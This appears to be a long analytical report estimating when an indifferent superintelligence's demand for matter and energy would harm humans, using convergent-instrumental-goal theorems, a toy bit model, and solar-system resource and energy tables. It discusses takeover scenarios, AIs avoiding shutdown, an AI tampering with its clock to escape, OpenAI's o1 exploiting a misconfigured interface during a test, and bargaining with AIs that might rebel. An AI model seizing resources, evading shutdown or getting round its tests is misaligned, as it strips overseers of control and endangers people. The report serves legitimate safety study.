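# When an Indifferent Superintelligence's Demand for Resources Would Reach Humans

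## The question and the steps to an answer

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed for decades about what would happen to people if machines became far more capable than humanity and wanted matter and energy for their own purposes. One part of that disagreement is narrow enough to work on with arithmetic, namely whether the growth of an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people would start to harm them, and if so, how soon. The AI might build factories on Earth, mines on the asteroids or solar collectors around the Sun, and each of these would conflict with human needs at a different time, or perhaps not at all.

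Most people come to the question with one of two intuitions, the first being that space is big. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the mathematical physicist Tipler (2015) pointed out that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around a small planet, whereas AIs would have "the entire universe in which to expand", and concluded that they would leave Earth for good. The second intuition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI feels neither hatred nor love for you, but that you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People on both sides have quoted that sentence ever since.

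Both intuitions have some basis. Nearly all the matter and sunlight in the solar system is outside Earth, and atoms do have other uses. But neither intuition is enough to work out when the demand for resources would reach humans, or even the order of events.

### Room for both: a short history

The claim that space is large enough for everyone is older than the electronic computer. In 1929 the physicist Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, imagined humanity splitting in two, with a scientific minority mechanizing their bodies and moving into space. He noted that there might not be room for both types in the same world, and that the better organized kind would then reduce the other's numbers until it was no longer a serious inconvenience. Colonizing space "may offer a very convenient solution", because the old mankind could keep the Earth. This solution depends on the space-dwellers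 wanting the Earth to go on as it is. Bernal's space-dwellers do want this. They look on the people below with "a curious reverence", and might run the planet as a human zoo so discreetly that nobody in it notices.

By the 1990s, people were applying the idea to AI. In March 1999, Billy Brown wrote on a mailing list that he doubted a sufficiently advanced machine would trouble itself over "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in the same thread, in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), that if the AI is better off with the atoms, "however slightly", then everyone could be dead, unless people had been wise enough to make the machine ethical.

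Tipler's later version relies on abundance and on the claim that AIs will come into the world with a "non-violent scientific attitude", free of the tribal past that makes humans fight. In the same essay, Tipler expects them to colonize the Moon and Mars or "perhaps, take the planets apart", and abundance gives them no reason to stop before they get to Earth. Tipler also compares them to humans, almost all of whom left the East African Rift Valley, where humans began. The comparison doesn't help much, because expanding populations don't usually vacate the place they started from, and millions of people live and farm in the Rift Valley today.

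In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that most AIs will find the rest of the solar system more interesting than "our thin film of biosphere", which catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, because space offers far more. He added that life will keep fascinating some of them, at least until they have worked out how it functions, so their interest may not protect people for long. In *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, Kornetzke (2026) asked why a machine would fight billions of "territorial primates over one inhabited rock" when nearly everything else in reach is empty. The difficulty of a fight is a fair consideration, but it protects people only while they can still make a fight difficult.

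### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans, and humanity as a whole, at reaching goals in the world. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) follows Bostrom in using a weaker definition, which requires only that a machine outperform the best human brains in practically every field. This report includes humanity as a whole because the AI in question has to prevail against eight billion people who control armies and power stations.

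An AI is indifferent if it places no value, positive or negative, on what happens to humans. (In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model, the AI's score doesn't depend on the state of the humans' region.) Such an AI could still study every acre of farmland closely, for reasons that have nothing to do with the farmers, though people often take indifference to mean that it would overlook the Earth. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives two similar examples from human behavior. Humans evolved above ground and have no particular feelings about rock a hundred meters down, yet they dig enormous pit mines. They also ferment grass that no human wants to eat, because cattle will eat it.

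Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recount an example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in which a machine tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. Although this goal has nothing to do with the Earth or people, the machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for proofs more efficiently.

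In an exchange that the economist Caplan (2016) published, Yudkowsky said that leaving humans alive has an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the AI could have made from their atoms.

### Why indifference is its own case

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued that the more plausible danger is that human survival takes scarce resources for which AIs may have other uses. Soares made the same point on the podcast Clearer Thinking: if AIs do not care at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues left the case of an AI that hates people to science fiction. Such an AI would go looking for people and give up resources to harm them. Unused resources in the asteroid belt would then protect nobody, so counting resources would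 be of very little use in predicting when the AI would reach humans.

An AI that cared slightly about humans might never harm anyone, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* by Soares (2023). Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that with so little to gain, "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate". A slight dislike of humans would therefore be as decisive as a slight fondness.

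If an AI is exactly indifferent to humans, the outcome depends only on what it gains from a resource, what it loses by taking it, and when it does so, all of which we can try to estimate. That does not make exact indifference likely. Christiano sees many ways a mind could end up caring a little about the civilization that created it. He also thinks three other routes to mass death are more probable than pure indifference: war between AIs, killing during a takeover (AIs gaining effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them), and AI preferences that conflict with human survival for reasons other than the quantity of resources. Soares thinks that getting a very capable AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the goals its makers intend. The question is unsettled, and exact indifference is best treated as a baseline for asking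 how much a slight preference for or against human survival would change the outcome.

Keeping the cases apart also helps in judging reassurances. The technology journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. He may be right, but this is a claim about whether the AI would care about us, and it would apply equally if the solar system contained only the Sun and the Earth. People tend to switch between claims about care and claims about space when one is challenged. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, complains that readers who lose the point about space answer that the machines will love us like parents, while readers who lose the point about love answer that the solar system is large.

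### Four ways of reaching humans

"Reaching humans" can mean several things, and people who disagree about dates often have different ones in mind. Four thresholds cover the range.

1. **Outbidding.** AI-run industry offers more for land, electricity and other necessities than people can pay. Markets and property still work, and nobody has to attack anyone. Horses went through something like this when cars arrived: their numbers collapsed, because, as Yudkowsky remarks, it is not always profitable to pay a horse enough hay to live on. Most of those that remain have owners who like horses.

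2. **Habitat damage.** Industry's heat, pollution and appetite for land make parts of the Earth unlivable and kill many people, while others survive. Christiano considers this the neglected case. In the reply to Soares, the wrecking of Earth's climate by rapid industrialization comes out as both more important than anything built around the Sun and easier to picture.

3. **Habitat destruction.** No one can live unprotected anywhere on Earth. The cause might be heat at the surface, or it might be a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun that together capture much of its light. If those collectors take the light that would have fallen on Earth and send nothing back, the biosphere freezes. As Soares observes, the AI then has no need of your personal biomass in order to kill you.

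4. **Use as material.** The AI takes living things apart for fuel or raw material, and eventually the planet too.

Yudkowsky's line about atoms, read literally, concerns only the last of these, and human bodies would supply little material. A calculation made for this reference, assuming eight billion people at 50 kilograms each, gives 400 million tonnes, about a fifth of the steel the world makes in a year. The rest of the biosphere is worth more. Soares, who warns that he is citing the figure from memory, says that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land. If we assume 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, nearly all of it on land, twice that in dry matter, 18 megajoules per kilogram, and average sunlight at the ground of 200 watts per square meter, burning all of it would release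 as much energy as about eight days of sunlight on the continents.

The fourth threshold could matter to an AI in a great hurry, but humans would have little reason to watch for it, because the third would ordinarily have already killed everyone without artificial shelter. The order is not fixed, though. An AI with no use for markets could skip outbidding humans, and collectors near the Sun could in principle darken the Earth before factories overheated it. Two forecasters may agree even if one says "centuries", meaning the dismantling of the planet, and the other says "decades", meaning a ruined climate.

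### What the estimate takes for granted

The estimate assumes that the AI can act freely and that humans cannot stop it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge the same assumption in their own model, which describes what a powerful agent would do "assuming it could find some way to do it". This is a large assumption. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, cites that year's International AI Safety Report for the view that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. Any dates in the estimate therefore count from when people can no longer intervene, whenever that is, and a probability of harm would have to include the chance that people never lose that ability.

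Some critics think the assumption hides most of the difficulty. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Kaveh (2026) criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a superintelligence kills all humans in 2030, when they are in the way of its spreading factories and solar panels. Kaveh objects that such scenarios treat the physical world like a chessboard, on which the smarter player must win somehow, and that nobody could prepare a synchronized global attack without being detected. A later section discusses whether an AI would have to deal with humans before it could grow freely. Kaveh also objects that hauling enough material to build a machine civilization takes a long time. This would be true even if humans put up no resistance, so it belongs in the estimate as a limit on the speed of growth.

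The first step is to decide how much the AI wants and how soon it wants it. The next is to list what the solar system holds and what the AI would take first. From there, we can estimate when industry on Earth would crowd out or overheat people, and when collectors around the Sun would darken or heat the planet. We then estimate what the AI would give up by sparing humans and ask whether anything would lead it to accept that loss. Finally, we check whether the AI would have reasons to remove humans earlier than the resource figures suggest, and whether the conflict could be postponed indefinitely.

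### "There is more elsewhere"

The most common mistake is to infer that a superintelligence would leave Earth's resources alone because there are more elsewhere. Yudkowsky found this inference in wide use in 2024 among effective accelerationists (e/accs), who want AI development to go faster, and answered it with the example of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. Arnault had $170 billion, and $77 was about the same share of that fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output, but he still wasn't going to send you $77. He could easily spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he would depends far more on wanting the cookie than on having $170 billion.

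Soares corrects the inference by comparing the biosphere's energy with the energy needed to harvest it, instead of with the Sun's. If the biosphere holds more energy than harvesting it would use, an indifferent AI has reason to take it even though the Sun holds more, since the AI "can just harvest both". The AI could still have reason to leave some resources alone, just as mining companies leave low-grade ore in the ground when digging it up would cost more than the metal sells for. But someone who defends the Earth this way has to show, without relying on the size of Jupiter, that taking the Earth's land, sunlight and rock would use more resources than it yields.

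Abundance still matters in other ways. An AI with a limited number of factories will put them where they produce the most, which may be away from Earth for a long time. And the more resources there are elsewhere, the smaller the share the AI gives up by sparing the Earth, so the less it would need to care about humans to do so. This is the sound part of Christiano's argument, and it fails only if the AI does not care at all.

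The line about atoms can mislead readers about timing. An AI would gain something by taking the Earth apart, but we can't infer from that alone when it would do so, because it might have many higher priorities.

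## Decide how much the AI wants, and how soon

An AI that needs only the output of one power station would have little reason to disturb anyone, but one that can always use more power would eventually want the sunlight that falls on Earth. So before working out how fast an AI could grow, an estimator has to decide what it would do with the growth and how much it minds waiting. Some mathematics gives a fairly clear answer to whether an indifferent AI would strip an inhabited region of its resources, but doesn't show when it would do so.

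### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into n regions. At every time step the AI picks an action in each region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its present state. The AI also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it has allocated there, and every action returns some resources to the stock, possibly more or less than it used. "Resources" here include machines and techniques as well as matter and energy. Space travel, for instance, is modeled as a distant region where the AI's actions have no effect until it has the resources the trip requires.

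The AI scores the final state of the universe by adding up a score, or utility, for each region:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The AI then follows whichever feasible plan ends with the highest total score. Let h be the region where people live. An indifferent AI gives h the same score, c, whatever happens there, so it acts in h only to raise its score elsewhere.

The central idea is the *cheap lunch*, a course of action in one region that gives back everything the AI puts into it and at some point gives back more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later repay it. (Their definition is a little stricter than the example. Every single step has to return what it used, so panels that need two years to pay for themselves are a cheap lunch only if a time step lasts at least two years.)

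The first theorem is weak. If a cheap lunch is available in h and needs only resources that the AI's best plan does not use, an indifferent AI loses nothing by taking it.

Theorem 2 matters most here because it gives conditions under which every optimal plan extracts resources from h. Let u be the best score the AI can reach outside h without drawing anything from h. The theorem applies if some plan b for the outside regions has U(b) > u and a cheap lunch in h can supply the extra resources b needs. A plan that extracts nothing from h scores at most u outside h, and h adds a constant c, so the plan's total is at most u + c. Combining b with the cheap lunch scores U(b) + c, which is higher, so a plan that extracts nothing from h cannot be optimal.

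Theorem 3 relaxes the assumption of exact indifference. Let Δ be the gap between the AI's highest and lowest possible scores for h, which is the most that anything happening there could matter to it. If U(b) > u + Δ, every optimal plan still extracts resources from h. Even if the combined plan takes h from its best state to its worst, the AI's score for h falls by only Δ, and the AI gains more than that outside h.

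### Four bits by hand

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The AI can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X, or it can spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score for a region is the number of 1s multiplied by the region's weight.

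We calculated the following four-bit version for this reference. It has two regions of two bits each. The outside region starts as 00 and has weight 1. The human region starts as 10, the state people prefer, and has weight 0. The AI starts with no energy.

If the AI leaves people alone, it can at best burn one outside bit and use the energy to flip the other. The outside region then ends as X1, which scores 1, so u = 1. If it instead burns both human bits, it gets two units of energy, flips both outside bits and scores 2. Since this is more than u, Theorem 2 applies, and the human region ends as XX.

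Suppose the AI now cares about the human region, with weight v for each 1 in it. Leaving the region as it is scores 1 + v, because the 1 already there now counts, and stripping it still scores 2. So the AI strips the region if v is below 1. If v is above 1, the AI does best by burning an outside bit and using the energy to turn the human region into 11, for a score of 2v. Except when v is exactly 1, where the options tie, the arrangement that people wanted never survives. Theorem 3 guarantees stripping only for v below ½, since Δ is 2v here and 2 > 1 + 2v requires v < ½. Between ½ and 1, the AI cares too much for the theorem to apply but still strips the region.

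A small change makes the AI satiable, meaning that limited resources can fully satisfy it. Suppose it wants a single 1 in the outside region and has no use for a second. It can get its 1 by burning either the other outside bit or one of the human bits, and both plans satisfy it fully. Theorem 2 no longer applies, because no plan beats u. But Theorem 1 still applies, and the AI has no reason to prefer the plan that spares people.

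### What the model leaves out

Time is the worst omission for estimating when the AI's demand would reach humans. Only the final state counts, so a plan that strips the human region near the end scores as well as one that strips it at the start. Theorem 2 could therefore be true of an AI that doesn't turn to Earth for ten million years.

The regions also affect each other only through the AI's stock of resources. Heat and shadow don't cross between them, so the model can't represent an AI that takes nothing from Earth but freezes it by building collectors in front of the Sun. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that independent regions are unrealistic. They also acknowledge that the model handles rival agents only if the AI can predict their responses, and that it assumes the AI finds the best possible plan. That is close to assuming the AI knows everything, whereas a real one would have to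 approximate. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* adds that searching for a better plan uses computing power, so an agent that takes this into account may settle for a milder plan. This is somewhat reassuring early on, but probably less so once the AI has plenty of spare computing power.

Finally, an AI might not score outcomes at all, or might score more than outcomes. It might refuse to do certain things no matter what it would gain, as many people do.

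None of this makes the proofs wrong. But a commenter on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* was right to object when its author called instrumental convergence proven. It is a claim about the world, and toy models can only show that something like it happens in toy models. (The commenter expected it to happen in a wide range of them, and to matter in reality.)

### Whom the theorems cover

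Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts Theorem 2 but finds it unsurprising, because we already knew that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat it badly. The usual argument for catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim, that a wide range of AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent can want power without going that far, just as most people want money but few rob banks, because they also want other things.

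Two of Thorstad's objections apply directly to the Bit Universe. First, the weight on the human region is set from outside the model, presumably by the designers, who could make it large so that resources would flow into that region. Second, designers could fix the problem by penalizing any act according to the chance that people would judge it catastrophic, or by telling the AI to ignore acts for which that chance is too high.

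Both objections are about which AI gets built. If we assume the AI is indifferent, the weight is zero and there is no such safeguard, so Theorem 2 still holds. The four-bit example also suggests why a large weight might not be enough. With v above 1, the AI devotes a lot of resources to people and gives them 11 when they wanted 10. Thorstad would say that this is not obviously bad, and it wouldn't be if the designers had put the weight on the right thing. The main question in AI alignment is whether they can do that, and these theorems don't help answer it.

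Thorstad also criticizes a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about keeping options open. In a simple example, an AI can either shut down, and stay in that one state forever, or enter a room from which it can reach several states. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, more favor the room than favor shutdown, because the room has more places where a high reward might land. In this sense most goals favor avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the AI can never leave, where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most AIs should now choose Dreamland. If they would, we have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because any sensible AI can see that one sheep-counting state is worth about as much as another, then counting states is a poor guide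 to behavior.

This seems to me<br>

a strong objection to arguments that count goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof counts nothing of the kind, so the objection leaves it untouched.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts more of the power-seeking thesis than Thorstad does. Suppose we know nothing about an AI's goals except that it has some, so every outcome is equally likely to be its favorite. Tarsney measures the AI's power by the range of probabilities over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option offers everything that another does and more, the AI is more likely than not to choose it, and if the option widens the range in every direction, the AI is practically certain to choose it. But most real choices trade one kind of power for another, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of power can predict all of them.

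The proof uses an example with four outcomes. One option lets the AI rule out a single outcome and get one of the other three at random. The other lets it raise the chance of a single outcome to ½, with ⅙ for each of the rest. An AI that is happy with any outcome but one is certain to be satisfied with the first option, but has only a five in six chance with the second. An AI that is happy with only one outcome has a one in three chance with the first option and a one in two chance with the second. The easily pleased AI therefore prefers the option that protects it from the worst outcome, while the demanding AI prefers the one that makes its target more likely. We can't tell which option an unknown AI will take until we know which kind it is.

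Nearly any goal is easier to reach with near-absolute power, so Tarsney expects most AIs to be tempted by it, unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would require giving up too much. This reasoning predicts much less in a world crowded with rivals of similar strength. An AI that humans cannot stop is closer to having near-absolute power within reach, as long as no other AI can stop it either.

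### Three choices for the estimator

The first choice is whether the AI's wants have a limit. A lower limit usually doesn't delay harm to people, though people often assume it does. In a calculation made for this reference, an AI's industry on Earth starts at 1 terawatt (a trillion watts) and doubles every year. We suppose, purely for illustration, that people start to suffer serious harm at 1,000 terawatts.

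| The AI is satisfied at | Harm begins | Growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100 terawatts | never | after 6.6 years |
| 10,000 terawatts | after 10 years | after 13.3 years |
| the Sun's whole output | after 10 years | after 48.4 years |
| no amount | after 10 years | when supplies run out |

A limit on how much the AI wants protects everyone only if it is below the level at which people are harmed. A higher limit doesn't delay the harm at all, because the AI is still growing at full speed when it passes that level. (The last two AIs would have to move most of their industry off the planet long before they finished, but the harm would already be done.) *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the same point without the numbers. An AI that wants only a few solar systems still begins on Earth,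 and using up the Earth first may be the most direct way to reach the others. Knowing that an AI can be satisfied is therefore of little use without knowing roughly how much would satisfy it.

The second choice is how patient the AI is, which we can express as a discount rate, or how much less it values a gain for each year of delay. As an invented example, suppose its first factories can either exploit what is close at hand on Earth, for a gain of 1 unit right away, or build an industry in space that yields 100 units in fifty years. The two plans are equally attractive at a discount rate of about 9.6 percent a year, and an AI with a higher rate starts on Earth. Moderate impatience should generally bring forward the date when the AI's demand for resources reaches humans, because people live where its industry begins. It also gives the AI more reason not to spare them, if sparing them means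 delay. But a patient AI could also reach humans early. Even with a discount rate of zero, it would want to grow quickly if slow growth meant losing something for good, and it would use Earth's materials early if they sped up that growth.

Extreme impatience has the opposite effect. In a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon imagined an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, since escaping would take several seconds. She noted that this might fail, because the AI could tamper with the clock that measures its time or, if its designers gave it a more robust notion of time, might try to invent a time machine.

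The third choice is whether the AI has one goal or many. An AI with several goals is insatiable if any one of them is. The supplement gives the example of a person who wants enough oxygen, which is easy to satisfy, and also wants to make the world better, which could absorb any amount of effort. Yudkowsky expects training to produce something like a hundred separate wants, at least one of which can always be satisfied a little better with a little more energy. If each of a hundred wants had an independent 1 percent chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is would be 63 percent. With ten wants, it would be 10 percent. Independence is a generous assumption, since all the wants come from the same training. If they tend to be limited or unlimited together, the chance could be much closer to 1 percent. Having many wants also raises the chance that at least one favors people.

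### Would a satisfied AI stay satisfied?

Yudkowsky has two further reasons to think that satiable AIs don't settle the matter. The more practical one is that developers replace AIs that do little. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another, and if OpenAI gave up, its competitors wouldn't. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from the same supplement, reports that labs have already done this on a small scale by retraining AIs that acted a bit lazy to push harder.

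This is a good argument about dates, because the date depends on the first AI that isn't easily satisfied, however many others come before it. If developers build ten superintelligences in a row and each has an even chance of being easily satisfied, the chance that all ten are is about one in a thousand. But the argument works only if people still control what gets built. Once an easily satisfied AI has taken over, nobody can replace it, and it may well prevent anyone from building a competitor. Yudkowsky also allows for another exception, an international treaty that shuts down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

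Yudkowsky's evidence that training makes AIs try hard comes from a test of OpenAI's model o1. The model had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but the software had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to start a fresh copy of the software with a command that printed the string. Yudkowsky compares o1 to Stockfish, a chess program that plays hard for every pawn without feeling anything about them.

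Both examples show tenacity, which is different from wanting a lot. The model's task was complete once it had the string, and Stockfish has nothing left to do after checkmate. The supplement suggests that uncertainty could turn the tenacious pursuit of a small goal into a large demand for resources. An AI whose only aim is to paint one car red can never be completely sure that the car is red, or that nobody will ever paint it blue. It could spend any amount of energy on checking and on building defenses, even against aliens who might turn up in millions of years. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. Going from one chance in a million to one in ten million gains the AI very little, but if it is indifferent to everything else, it will still seek the extra resources. It stops only when getting more would endanger the car, or if it counts the job as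 done above some level of confidence.

Yudkowsky's last argument is about AIs with such a threshold. A very lazy person seems safe to be around until they can create a hard-working servant to do everything for them. *Can we just make it lazy?* says that satisficing AIs, which accept any outcome that is good enough, "aren't a stable equilibrium". Such an AI wouldn't mind building a more energetic successor, or removing its own laziness, if that were an easy way to get the job done.

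An AI that dislikes effort has a reason to build the servant, but for an AI that merely stops when the job is done, the servant is only one acceptable plan among many. *Unoptimised vs antioptimised* explains that a satisficer has little incentive to transform the universe but isn't penalised for doing so. A safe design would have to score transforming the universe worse than being lazy. The servant is also dangerous only if it wants more than its maker did. If its goal is one red car, it would have to care about certainty in a way that its maker didn't, and a maker clever enough to build a superintelligence might notice this. The argument therefore shows that laziness alone is not a safeguard, but not that a lazy AI would probably end up consuming the solar system.

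Yudkowsky and Soares make that stronger prediction in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*. They expect that laziness trained into an AI would be superficial and would wear off as the AI grew capable enough to cure cancer. Their main reason is that a planning mind is simpler and more stable if it keeps pushing the world in some direction than if it pushes a little, stops, and never builds anything that pushes harder. They may be right, but nobody has tested the prediction on an AI anywhere near that capable.

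### AIs that would rather not gamble

More recent work looks for AIs whose wants are modest enough to bargain with. *Risk-Averse AIs*, published in June 2026 by the research group Forethought, recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Its main example is an AI that values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which climbs quickly toward 1 but never reaches it. Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing, while humans have a 51 percent chance of keeping a promise to pay it. The universe is worth almost exactly 1 to the AI, so rebelling is worth about 0.5. For the AI to prefer the promise, the payment must satisfy 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01w)) > 0.5, which requires about $394.

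According to the proposal, which is for AIs that might lose, an AI almost certain of success would still rebel. Salamon had also concluded that a deal is possible only while the AI thinks a reward is more likely than a successful escape. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrusted AIs under control, has a similar idea in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. If an AI mostly wants something developers can easily provide, such as a high score on its tasks, they could just give it the score for as long as they don't catch it misbehaving. In theory, an AI that is 99 percent satisfied, and 90 percent sure that the arrangement will last, would attempt a takeover only if it rated its chances above 89 percent. Redwood Research doesn't expect this to hold for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. It also warns about mixed motives. If nine-tenths of what drives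 an AI is easy to satisfy and one-tenth is a dangerous ambition, then satisfying the easy part may leave the ambition to determine what the AI does.

The risk-averse AI is never satisfied, and this is the important point for an estimate that starts when people can no longer intervene. A second planet is worth almost nothing to it, but still something, so Theorem 2 applies to it as it does to any AI that prefers more to less. *Risk-Averse AIs* also suggests training the AI to work just as hard for a dollar when it has $1,000 as when it has $10. This makes it a better employee, but it removes one of the few things that might have kept a rich AI from wanting the Earth as well, which is that it could have decided, as rich people sometimes do, that the next dollar wasn't worth the trouble.

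Risk could stop it. With $1,000 secure, the example AI is so close to its maximum that it would not try for the whole universe if the attempt carried more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance of losing everything (calculated for this reference from the same formula). So even a slight risk might keep it from expanding across the Earth. But it would be just as unwilling to accept a 1 in 22,000 chance that people would one day take its $1,000 away.

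## List the solar system's resources and the order of taking them

A risk-averse AI might settle for $1,000, but an AI with even one open-ended want will seek matter and energy. Although nearly all of both is in the Sun, the AI would take the Earth's surface early and the Sun last, because gravity, distance and the location of its first factories also affect the order.

### What there is to take

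The table below, calculated for this reference from standard astronomical values, treats each body as a sphere of uniform density and each machine as perfectly efficient. The last column shows how long the Sun takes to put out the energy needed to pull a body apart and scatter the pieces. (Real bodies are denser toward the center. This adds about a tenth to the figure for Earth and more than doubles the one for the Sun.)

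| | Mass (Earth = 1) | Sunlight caught, parts in 10 billion | Energy to lift 1 kg away, megajoules | Solar output needed to take it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 333,000 | – | 190,000 | 19 million years |
| Jupiter | 318 | 20 | 1,800 | 170 years |
| Saturn | 95 | 4 | 630 | 18 years |
| Uranus and Neptune | 32 | 0.3 | 230 and 280 | 2.4 years |
| Earth | 1 | 4.5 | 63 | 6.7 days |
| Venus | 0.82 | 7.8 | 54 | 4.7 days |
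| Mars | 0.11 | 0.6 | 13 | 3.5 hours |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 4.4 | 9 | 1.3 hours |
| Moon | 0.012 | 0.3 | 3 | 5 minutes |
| Asteroid belt | 0.0004 | almost none | at most 0.13 | under a second |
| Carbon in all living things | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | – | 63 | – |
| Carbon in human bodies | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | – | 63 | – |

The carbon figures come from a census of life on Earth by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* restates its total of 550 billion tonnes, and *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2 Have the Same* lists 0.06 billion tonnes for humans. According to *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, Bar-On and colleagues take carbon to be 15 percent of an animal's live weight, so 400 million tonnes of people would contain 60 million tonnes of carbon, which matches the listed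 figure.

Earth has about 3 parts in a million of the solar system's mass. Even without the Sun its share is only 0.2 percent, because Jupiter alone has 71 percent of what remains. But Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium. An AI that wants iron, silicon and oxygen would do better to compare Earth with the other rocky bodies, and here the claim that there is far more elsewhere runs into trouble. Venus, Mars, Mercury and the Moon together weigh almost exactly as much as Earth, so Earth has about half the rock in the inner solar system. (The giant planets probably contain more rock than that, under thousands of kilometers of gas.)

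The asteroid belt would be a good early source of material, but not a substitute for a planet. Many skeptics have asked why an AI wouldn't "go mine asteroids or something", as an imaginary one does in Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, but the whole belt has only about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass, or 3 percent of the Moon's. Asteroids are attractive because they have almost no gravity and some have metal at the surface, whereas most of Earth's iron sank into the core long ago.

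The common intuition that space offers far more than Earth is right about sunlight. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, gives the Sun's output as 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, more than 100 trillion times the world's electricity production. Earth catches 4.5 parts in 10 billion of it, or about 170,000 terawatts. All eight planets together catch about 4 parts in a billion, and nearly all the rest leaves the solar system. An AI that wants a sizable share of the light therefore has to put collectors in open space, and Earth's daylight would add almost nothing to what they caught. It would matter to an AI whose entire industry still runs on less than 170,000 terawatts, as all human industry does today.

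### The energy cost of leaving

Lifting a kilogram off a planet takes an energy of GM/R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. For Earth this is 63 megajoules, or 17.5 kilowatt-hours, slightly more than the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminum. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that energy costs $1.75.

Reaching low orbit takes only about half as much energy, yet Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the present cost at roughly $1,500 a kilogram. Almost all of that goes on rockets and the people who build and fly them. Forethought estimates that Starship, the very large rocket SpaceX is developing, could in principle cut the cost to about $13 a kilogram if each vehicle flew often enough, because propellant and ground operations would then be nearly the only expenses. Earth's gravity is therefore a serious obstacle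 for humans, who have only just begun to reuse rockets, but it would be a much smaller one for an AI with cheap machines and plenty of power.

Taking apart a whole planet of mass M and radius R requires (3/5)GM²/R of energy. The factor of 3/5 arises because the planet's pull weakens as it shrinks, so the average kilogram takes less energy to remove than the first. Earth has 18 times Mercury's mass, and each kilogram takes about 7 times as much energy to lift, so dismantling Earth takes about 125 times as much energy. That is about a week of the Sun's full output for Earth, compared with about an hour for Mercury.

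The estimates of an hour for Mercury and a week for Earth assume the Sun's full output, which an AI could use only after surrounding the Sun with collectors. With only the sunlight that falls on Earth, dismantling Mercury would take about 320,000 years and dismantling Earth about 40 million (also calculated for this reference). An AI would presumably begin with a small part of Mercury and use the energy from the first collectors to lift the material for the next. It couldn't dismantle Earth early on, because it would first need an enormous industry in space.

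The table also leaves out the Sun's gravity. Moving a kilogram from Mercury's orbit out to Earth's takes about 700 megajoules, eleven times the energy needed to escape Earth's gravity, unless the AI lets the pressure of sunlight push it out slowly. Mercury is therefore the obvious source of material for collectors close to the Sun, but the Moon and Earth itself are better sources for building anything near Earth.

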